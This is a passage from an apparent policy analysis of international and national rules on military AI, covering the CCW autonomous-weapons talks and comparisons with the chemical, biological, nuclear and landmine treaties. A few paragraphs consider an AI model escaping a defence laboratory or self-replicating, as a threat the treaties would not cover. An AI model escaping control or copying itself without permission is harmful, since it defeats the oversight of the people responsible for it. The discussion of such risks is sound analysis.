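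The A Coruña text had twenty points, covering subjects such as human oversight of AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. None of them was enforceable, and many describe what a competent army would want to do anyway. Even so, officials from several countries told reporters that they were reluctant to weaken their competitive position. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side would be better off if everyone showed restraint but fears being the only one to do so.

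The outcome at A Coruña complicates the case for separate agreements. Governments friendly to armed forces had designed this purely military process, yet over 40 percent of its supporters dropped out when asked to agree to very little. Horowitz and Kahn attribute much of this to the Trump administration's effect on alliances, since countries unsure where they stand with Washington hesitate to sign statements it might oppose. If they are right, the support could return under another president. They want the middle powers to continue without the United States and China, which might well help smaller armies use AI more safely but would have little effect on the two countries that build nearly all frontier models.

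### The General Assembly resolutions

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, with the United States voting in favour. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. According to Bruun and colleagues, only 31 states sent any, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. In his report, published in June 2025, the Secretary-General urged every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI.

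A second resolution passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with five abstentions. This time the United States voted against, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China neither opposed it nor abstained. The resolution's main practical step was to arrange three days of informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026.

Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. This objection makes more sense as a response to what the three-day meeting might lead to than to the meeting itself, especially since Guterres had just asked for a permanent process. Klare connects the change in the American position to Trump's aim of American "global dominance" in AI and to technology leaders' claims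 that even mild international controls would hold them back. Bruun and colleagues attribute a similar American reversal on autonomous weapons partly to the change of administration and greater international tension.

In November 2025 the United States also opposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which the Assembly's disarmament committee approved by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The resolution called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. Biden had affirmed much the same principle in Lima, and a year after the vote Bessent announced something broader. The United States therefore seems to object more to the General Assembly's involvement than to human control. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of separate agreements who want bilateral deals, but much less so for those who hoped for a worldwide military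 agreement.

### UNIDIR's forum

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has tried to bring the major powers back into talks on military AI. It set up a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026, with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. In October it announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, due to open on the 22nd. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, "was vague on exactly what the initiative will do", according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

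In more specific parallel work with industry, UNIDIR is drafting voluntary guidelines for companies that design and develop military AI because, as Geiss argues, their decisions determine whether a system will be predictable and able to operate lawfully. The American contribution suggests that Washington will still support international work on military AI when that work is non-binding. Bruun and colleagues conclude that many of the discussions in 2025 were still exploratory, with states agreeing on terms and listing concerns instead of working out how to address them.

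### American self-restraint

A government can also limit its own armed forces without asking other states to do the same. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that would select and attack targets by themselves, once before formal development and again before fielding.

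The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon or define "appropriate". The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't apply to the cyber model. It was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI cited the 2023 text in describing its contract with the department. But the department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

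In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a presidential memorandum and a list of AI uses forbidden to national security agencies. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. They could not rely on it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless trained people oversaw the estimates. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The nuclear rule restored wording that had been dropped from the Political Declaration, and it went further than the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima three weeks later.

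The list's status has been uncertain since January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and told officials to review the policies that came out of it. The memorandum was one of those policies, though revoking the order didn't automatically cancel it. A related principle has a firmer basis because a president can't withdraw it alone. In its defence act of December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

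### How much these promises restrain

The international promises are all voluntary, so a government can let them lapse without announcing it. Within about a year of Trump's return to office, the United States had voted against a UN process it had supported, apparently let the Political Declaration lapse into inactivity, and declined to sign at A Coruña. Supporters of voluntary promises can answer that a treaty wouldn't bind a great power much more tightly, since nobody can force the United States or China to obey one. Presidents can leave treaties too, but doing so usually requires notice and a public decision.

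The lack of verification matters more for some promises than for others. The incident channel hardly needs inspectors, because each side will find out whether the other answers. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons can also hold to some extent without inspections, because each state has its own reasons to prevent accidental launches. A promise to keep humans involved in drone attacks is much less likely to hold. A drone that needs human approval to strike may lose to one that doesn't, and satellite images can't show which kind the enemy has. The promises that most need verification are therefore those that require an army to give up a military advantage, which are also the hardest to obtain.

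Separate agreements also mostly govern how armed forces use AI, not what they build. If a defence laboratory trained a model that escaped onto the internet, the escape would break neither the Lima promise nor the Shenzhen understanding, because nobody would have launched a weapon or an operation. Governments partly want this. In Guterres's report, many states asked for rules based on how AI is applied, not on the technology itself, although they also wanted those rules to cover design and development. The Political Declaration and Directive 3000.09 do cover development, but their purpose is to make weapons work as intended, and neither limits how capable a model may become.

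Two governments could in principle add limits on dangerous capabilities to a military agreement. No army wants its own model to escape, so a mutual promise to prevent self-replication might appeal to both sides for the same reason as human control of nuclear weapons. But a model that is close to being able to replicate itself may also be the most useful one for attacking networks, and an army that trusts its own precautions will be tempted to build it. People who think loss of control is a serious danger will therefore want more than a promise, while those who mainly fear accidental war between nuclear powers have more reason to be satisfied with separate agreements.

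Separate agreements could leave a gap if governments conclude a civilian treaty first and the military talks then stall, because armed forces would be exempt from the treaty and no military agreement would cover them. Drafters could guard against this by making the exemption depend on a military agreement. The civilian treaty might exempt the armed forces only of states that have joined such an agreement, or the exemption might expire after five years unless one exists. Either clause would give military powers a reason to keep negotiating, but also a reason to stay out of the civilian treaty, the outcome that separate talks were supposed to avoid.

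## Who has blocked rules on autonomous weapons, and why

Governments have spent twelve years trying to write one such military agreement, on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The talks have produced no binding rule. A few governments blocked binding rules, and the most important of them are large arms producers. The evidence that their defence ministries were behind this is much weaker, although a common explanation is that defence establishments were responsible. Supporters of exempting armed forces from AI red lines can cite that explanation as a warning that any treaty covering armed forces would also be blocked.

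### The talks up to September 2026

The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes it as a framework treaty from 1980 with five protocols, each setting rules for one category of weapon. The 1995 protocol, for example, banned blinding lasers before armies had used them. A protocol binds only the states that join it, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can stop the others from starting work on a new protocol.

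Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016 under a mandate that did not specify what their discussions should produce, according to PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament*. A formal expert group took over in 2017. In 2021 India and Cuba objected to most of its draft report, and SIPRI reports that the Belgian chair had to reissue it as a personal summary. The Congressional Research Service (2025) lists India as an opponent of a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons and Cuba as a supporter. Presumably India found the draft too strong and Cuba found it too weak, and the consensus rule allowed either country to block it.

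In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (wording repeated in CCW, 2025), but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. Support for going further grew, and in November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 44 states that thought the draft elements were a sufficient basis for negotiations. But the annual meeting that received the paper lasted 31 minutes (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*), and delegations skipped the general debate.

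The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to the report, states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command and limit what they target, where they operate and for how long. States should also be able to switch them off where feasible, and responsibility for using them cannot pass to a machine.

An earlier version contained several safeguards that American and Russian diplomats got removed in a closed session on the last day of the talks, according to a Washington Post investigation that 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) summarises in Chinese. The deleted passages would have required the weapons to work predictably and reliably, asked states to take ethics into account, and required a human to review any AI-selected target before the strike. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep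 up with the edits.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference that met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 had to decide what to do with the experts' elements. A clear majority wanted to negotiate a treaty, though its size depends on what is counted. In late October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiations. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument and only about a dozen that oppose one, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). At the conference itself, the campaign found 98 that supported or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reports. The strictest count is from August, when Stop Killer Robots (2026) listed 66 CCW parties, just over half of the membership, as ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

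The main proposals differed in both content and timetable. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty text within a year. Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted a voluntary document. The table uses the account of the conference papers and final document in a Japanese news report, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026).

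| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Trouble began on the first day, when Russia blocked the agenda during a dispute over the rights of observers, which Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) covered. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The fullest account of what followed is by Løvold, who works for Lex International and favours a treaty. The wording of the mandate changed as follows:

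- Early in the week, a clear majority backed the Peruvian proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which mark words that states haven't agreed. Someone had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand.
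- During the night this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same without the presumption.
- At about two on Saturday morning the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

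The last two changes matter most. States that agree to negotiate accept that they are seeking a deal, whereas experts can elaborate a document that no government intends to adopt. If the document doesn't mention prohibitions, it may only explain existing law. Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, even though the majority had already dropped its demand that the result be binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, states that the session ended just before five in the morning.

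Under the adopted mandate, the experts will meet twice in 2027, from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. They will draft an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, consider whether that law needs further development, and recommend in 2028 whether to adopt the result as a binding protocol. They must decide all of this by consensus.

The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate. The experts' previous task was to collect elements for a document, and they will now write it. That is some progress, but any state that refused a treaty in 2026 can refuse again in 2028.

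### The objectors' reasons

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

The claim that autonomous weapons can spare civilians is plausible for some weapons. A missile that recognises an ambulance and turns away is better than one that doesn't. But the ICRC wants to ban only weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict and weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would still allow such a missile, so precision isn't an argument against that ban. Precision is a better argument against banning all autonomous weapons, which most of the governments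 at the conference weren't asking for.

Russia's main argument is that existing law is enough. It told the CCW's parties that the law of war is "fully applicable" to autonomous weapons and doesn't need adapting to them (Russian Federation, 2024). Nearly everyone accepts that the law applies. The dispute is over whether rules requiring a commander to distinguish soldiers from civilians give enough guidance when the commander doesn't know which object the weapon will choose. Most governments at the conference thought the law wasn't written with automated targeting in mind.

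Russia and the United States also complain about unclear terms. In 2025 they and Israel opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Australia, Britain, Germany and others supported. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Russia called the phrase subjective and open to different interpretations, and the United States doubted that it was a settled concept. The complaint is reasonable, given how little "human control" has meant in the promises between the United States and China. But countries usually fix a vague term by negotiating a better one, and Russia and the United States have resisted doing so.

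India has kept a lower profile since it objected to the 2021 draft. It was not among the five countries that voted against negotiations in October 2026, which were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus.

Japan comes closest to arguing that rivals won't comply. In 2024 its government told the UN that it has no intention of developing lethal weapons that work without any human involvement, but that it wanted "effective rules" instead of legally binding ones. It thought that all states with advanced technology had to take part. Nihon Jiji Shimbun notes that North Korea and Russia voted against negotiations and China abstained, so a treaty without them would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. This is a serious argument for a state that is undecided about joining, but it doesn't explain why Russia or the United States would stop other states from binding themselves.

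### Whether defence ministries wrote these positions

Delegates in Geneva speak for their governments, and defence ministries may well write some of their statements. Some evidence supports this. At the conference, Russia cited its own earlier paper, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The American paper of November cited changes in military practice. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from "big arms-producing nations like the US, Russia and Israel".

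None of this shows who decided. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats made the September deletions with the help of lawyers, but didn't mention which ministries the lawyers came from. Josh Dorosin, the American official who argued in 2021 for a voluntary code of conduct instead of a treaty, was a State Department lawyer. According to corridor talk reported by Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation claimed in November 2026 to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. This could have been true or a tactic, but either way it doesn't show whose instructions were missing.

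The Pentagon's own rules are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the claim that soldiers objected to the limits. Directive 3000.09 contains several provisions similar to the passages that American diplomats helped to delete in September, including a reliance on human judgment when checking autonomous systems. The American armed forces had therefore already accepted, as internal policy, much of what their government wouldn't accept in a UN report. The government may object more to other countries writing the rules than to their content, or the Pentagon may want to be free to relax them. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and the government had not published the new version by late September. If the new version drops the same safeguards, the second explanation will be more plausible, although the order came from the White House rather than the Pentagon.

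Governments' objections can protect commercial as well as military interests. Just before the experts adopted their report, Turkey, which exports armed drones, stated for the record that nothing in it should affect "legitimate research, development and industrial activities" or require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. Turkey also opposed any step towards a binding instrument.

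### Military interest, the consensus rule and great-power rivalry

Military interest alone doesn't distinguish the objectors from other states. France, Germany, Italy, Norway and Sweden all make advanced weapons, and all backed the 2025 paper on starting negotiations. So did Pakistan, whose army has great political power and whose main rival is India. Stop Killer Robots notes that the paper's supporters include states that have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. Britain falls between the two groups. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) reports that Britain supports the phrase about human judgment and control but didn't join the 50 states that called for a negotiating mandate in October.

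Some of this support may be insincere. A government that expects Russia and the United States to block a treaty can ask for one without preparing its army to obey it, and nobody will know which supporters meant it until there is a text to sign. Still, the Congressional Research Service's table lists France, Germany and Spain as opponents of an outright ban, and all three now want binding rules. That looks like a considered position, since their governments want to use some autonomous weapons and prohibit others.

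The consensus rule explains how so few objectors could prevail. The same question got 163 votes in New York on 29 October and failed in Geneva three weeks later. The rule also shaped the drafting, because the majority kept making concessions to win over delegations that had little reason to move. The CCW has not passed a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny. (A protocol of 2003 deals with clearing up explosives after a war.)

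The consensus rule lets a state block a protocol but doesn't explain why it would, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned blinding lasers under the same rule. The objections are also slightly puzzling, because a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out.

Turkey's statement suggests why governments would block negotiations instead of letting them proceed and refusing to sign the treaty. Turkey insisted that accepting the word "must" in several paragraphs did not mean acknowledging that they reflect "settled rules of customary international law". Customary law arises from what states generally do and accept as binding, and it can bind a state that never signed a treaty. A widely supported treaty could also make some weapons disreputable, as the landmine treaty did. A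 government worried about these effects will want to stop negotiations, because refusing to sign afterward would be too late to prevent them.

Rivalry between great powers is the hardest of the three causes to isolate. American and Russian delegates took the same side one night, which is hard to explain if each power refuses limits because it fears the other. The East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank that 凤凰网 cites, has a better explanation, which combines the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI with Russia's distrust of Western-led rules. It adds that both countries are nuclear powers with permanent seats on the Security Council, which gives them a similar position in arms control.

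US behaviour over time suggests that the change of administration explains part of the country's opposition to rules. The United States already opposed a binding treaty under President Biden, when it proposed the code of conduct, and that resistance may well reflect a lasting military interest. But its attitude to milder UN texts, on both autonomous weapons and military AI in general, changed after January 2025. The White House reversed its view of the UN in those months, which probably explains the shift better than military need does, since the Pentagon still needed drones.

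The claim that defence establishments blocked the rules is partly right. Military interest probably explains why several powerful governments have never wanted a treaty, but it doesn't explain why the United States fought over a non-binding report with weaker provisions than its own directive. It also wouldn't have been enough to block the rules without a procedure that lets one state stop 127 others.

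### What the case implies for an exemption

A treaty on autonomous weapons can't exempt armed forces, because they are its subject. The failure to agree on one therefore shows how hard it is to make rules that cover them, at least in a forum where every military power has a veto. Two major powers resisted even a text that, in the ICRC's view, reflected no agreement on prohibitions and mostly confirmed general principles of existing law.

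Exempting armed forces from a red lines treaty would not necessarily persuade the states that have blocked rules on autonomous weapons to join. The Geneva talks did not test this and could not have. If the United States objects partly to international rules on AI in general, an exemption would address only the military part of its objection. Even if states did agree on a treaty, it would not necessarily be useful.

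Autonomous weapons are also an unusually hard case. Armies already use fairly autonomous weapons, find them valuable and can see their enemies using them. A red line against models that copy themselves without permission would require armies to give up something they have less reason to want. A red line against models that attack networks on their own would be closer to the Geneva case, since the ministry in the cyber example wants the weapon because it works.

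### Definitions that work as exemptions

States that can't exempt their armed forces from a weapons treaty can still try to define its scope so that it leaves out their weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CCW talks have excluded existing weapon systems from the start, which in effect exempts any weapon already in service, however autonomous it is.

The word "lethal" could also have exempted some weapons from the rules. The talks have always concerned "lethal autonomous weapon systems". GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft, uses the term for weapons combined with technology that lets them find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. A drone that hunts for enemy radars and destroys them often kills the radar's crew, but its maker designed it to destroy equipment. The rules would cover this drone if "lethal" means able to kill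 people, but not if it means designed to kill people. Under the second reading, a maker could exempt almost any weapon by describing it as designed to destroy equipment.

Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function. The Dutch chair recorded on 4 September that the group had considered these proposals and not adopted them. The chair explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, so the test is what a system can do. The proposals would have amounted to an exemption based on purpose. They would have shared the weakness of such exemptions in civilian law, which is that the maker chooses the purpose and the user can change it.

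A third dispute concerned how much a human has to decide. The definition excludes weapons for which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the moment to strike and the specific target or "specific group of targets". If an officer sends a missile after a particular convoy of lorries, the missile falls outside the definition, but it falls inside if the officer tells it to destroy any armoured vehicle it finds in a valley, because the weapon then selects the target. The chair put this distinction on record because delegations had asked what "specific group of targets" meant. Under a looser reading, "all armoured vehicles" would count as a specific group, and an army could exclude nearly any weapon from the definition by naming a category of targets before launch.

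The chair's explanations are not part of the definition, and Turkey recorded its own understandings at the same meeting. It said the definition was descriptive and would not prejudge future understandings. It also read the report as allowing a weapon to act autonomously, for example to navigate or protect itself, within "mission parameters" that a person had approved beforehand. This is harmless for navigation, but an officer could approve mission parameters that cover a whole city for a month. The experts who meet in March 2027 will have to decide whether a weapon that then chooses its own targets is still under human control.

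## How earlier treaties treated armed forces

The talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty, but governments have concluded treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, landmines and greenhouse gases. These treaties treat armed forces in very different ways. For each, it matters whether the treaty covered armed forces and whether the leading military powers (mainly the United States, Russia and China) joined and complied.

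### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes no exception for armed forces. Under the treaty, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces, members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons (OPCW, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). Each member had 30 days to declare its stocks and their exact location. It then had to open them to inspectors and destroy them within ten years of the treaty's entry into force.

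The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, because industry needs too many poisonous chemicals for a total ban. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as farming and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity (such as rocket fuel), and law enforcement. The convention therefore allows police to use tear gas on a crowd but prohibits armies from using it as a method of warfare.

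This is an exemption by purpose, like the one in the EU's AI Act, but it also limits quantities, which inspectors can check. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs only a little nerve agent, so several tonnes would be hard to justify. The law enforcement clause has been harder to police. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. The treaty's members did not decide until December 2021 that law enforcement doesn't include spraying people with chemicals of this kind.

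The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. By August 2025 members had destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

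The figure for destroyed chemical weapons doesn't include those a government hides. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemicals, but it misled inspectors about the rest and kept using chemical weapons. The Syrian human rights group SNHR reports that in June 2026, after the fall of the Assad government, the new authorities declared sites and munitions missing from the original declaration.

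Among the leading powers, Russia is the one whose compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention is most in doubt. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Britain's representative, Rampling (2026), accused Russia of using toxic chemicals along the front in Ukraine and of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison with a lethal toxin. Russia denies breaking the treaty. Britain and four other European states formally asked it for clarification on 5 March 2026, and it replied eight days later (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026).

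### How managed access works

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, including a secret military one. The host can't refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority. To make this tolerable to armed forces, the drafters devised managed access, under which the host may hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the rules. Suppose a state suspects that its rival keeps nerve agent at a naval base that also holds secret sonar equipment:

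1. The accusing state specifies the site and explains its suspicion. The host learns which site it is at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. The inspectors can't be nationals of either state.
2. The host accepts the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the base, or proposes another that takes in the whole of it. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's boundary stands.
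3. Meanwhile the host must record every vehicle that leaves. Once the inspectors arrive they watch the exits themselves and may check vehicles, though not people or private cars.
4. The host must let the inspectors inside the accuser's original boundary within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It briefs them on the base and points out what it considers sensitive. The inspectors propose a plan, and the two sides negotiate access place by place.
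5. The host may throw a cover over the sonar, remove papers and log off computers. It may insist that tests on samples show only whether listed chemicals or their traces are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.
6. For anything it has hidden, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that it has no connection with the suspected breach. It might lift part of the cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.
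7. The inspectors have 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. They then report what they found and how far the host cooperated.

The state hosting the inspection may take whatever measures it needs to protect national security, but it may not use them to conceal a breach. National security can therefore change how the inspection is carried out, but it doesn't exempt the state from the treaty. None of the AI rules adopted so far makes this distinction.

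A dishonest host could use the 108 hours to clear a building. To counter this, the treaty lets inspectors watch the exits and take samples, since chemical agents can leave traces that are hard to remove. The method relies partly on those traces, and a secret site of another kind might be easier to clean up.

Nobody knows how well managed access would work against a determined military power, because no member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for special missions, for example in Syria, Britain and Ukraine. The OPCW trains for challenge inspections, but 51 members have not yet said where inspectors should enter their countries. Its inspectors have made more than 3,500 visits to check chemical weapons, but these were to sites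 that governments had declared. The procedure is therefore good evidence of what military powers will sign, but much weaker evidence of what they will accept during an inspection.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers armed forces just as fully, but it has no inspectors. Its members promise never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Britain's original draft provided for on-site verification and banned research. The United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions when they negotiated the final wording between them.

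At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme grew to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven plants were on standby to make together thousands of tons of agents within a year if war seemed likely.

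The United States had accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty since 1984, but a defector forced the issue in October 1989. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with Moscow as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to close it. Russia then agreed to open its military laboratories to visits, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996.

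It is still unclear whether the programme ever ended. The US State Department (2025) assesses that Russia has a biological weapons programme and is breaking the treaty, which Russia denies. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas were more cautious in their history of the Soviet programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes their remark that, since outsiders don't know what has happened in three military laboratories since 1992, "perhaps the situation is better than might be feared".

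The lack of inspections also made it harder for an honest state to prove that it was complying. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but for more than a year afterwards American agencies used a double agent to send the Soviet Union false messages that it continued in secret. The treaty gave Soviet officials no way to check whether this was true. According to FAS, the messages may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg, who later drew on interviews with Soviet officials, concluded that they had no effect on the Soviet decision.

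Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention have failed so far. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections could expose secrets of its biodefence work and its drug companies. A working group is still discussing compliance and verification and meets again on 7 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

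### Nuclear submarine fuel

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, contains the largest exemption of the five. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons, subject to a loose duty to negotiate disarmament, and forbids all other members to acquire them. Those other members must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but only of their "peaceful nuclear activities" (InDepthNews, 2021). The treaty forbids them nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine reactors.

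Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard inspection agreement deals with those other uses. InDepthNews (2025) traces it to the talks of 1970 to 1972, where the governments that had kept such uses out of the treaty's inspections were also instrumental in getting the paragraph adopted. A state that wants to take uranium out of inspection for a submarine must:

- tell the IAEA what the activity is, and confirm that it hasn't promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes
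- promise not to make explosives from the material while it is out of inspection
- agree with the IAEA on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop
- keep the IAEA informed of how much material is out of inspection and what it consists of

VCDNP (2021), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, explains that inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but it has no power to approve the military activity or learn its secrets. Paragraph 14 is thus a conditional exemption in which the IAEA, an outside body, judges only the procedure.

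Paragraph 14 attracted little attention until September 2021, when Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a pact under which Australia will get nuclear-powered submarines. No country without nuclear weapons had ever used it. The submarines' reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, and a government paper that the IAEA circulated to its members puts the amount at four tonnes, enough for 160 bombs. The paper argues that this is quite different from a country developing its own submarines that run on low-enriched fuel. China has been the most persistent critic of the pact.

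In the UK government's *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors September 2025* (2025), the three AUKUS partners reply that the NPT's drafters foresaw nuclear submarines and that paragraph 14 exists for this purpose. They also insist that Australia may negotiate the details with the IAEA in confidence. In an earlier statement, the UK government's *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors March 2025* (2025), they promise that the IAEA will keep oversight of the material throughout the submarines' lives and that its board will see the finished arrangement.

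The partners seem to be right about the law. The better objection is that they set a precedent, and the next state to invoke the paragraph may be less trusted than Australia. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it meant to build nuclear propulsion for ships. Rauf (2022), a former IAEA official, wanted the NPT's members to close what he called a loophole. That would be difficult now because Australia's plans depend on the paragraph.

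### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, with no exception for armed forces. President Clinton had championed a ban early on, but when governments met in Oslo in September 1997 to finish the text, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, where mines help guard the border with the North. It also wanted to delay the main duties for nine years and to keep the anti-personnel mines it packs with anti-tank mines. Most of the governments there wanted a ban without exceptions and had the votes to adopt one. They refused these requests, and the United States stayed out of the treaty, as did Russia and China.

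Even so, the United States came close to observing the treaty for many years. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the country made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid for more mine clearance than anyone else. It also transferred no banned mines until 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine. This restraint was easy to undo, and in December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographical limits on American use of mines and let senior commanders decide where to use certain types.

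The treaty also lost members that had accepted it in full. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* (2026), and then Poland in February. All five cited the threat from Russia, which has never joined. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to resume making mines. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) objected that the withdrawals unnecessarily put civilians at risk.

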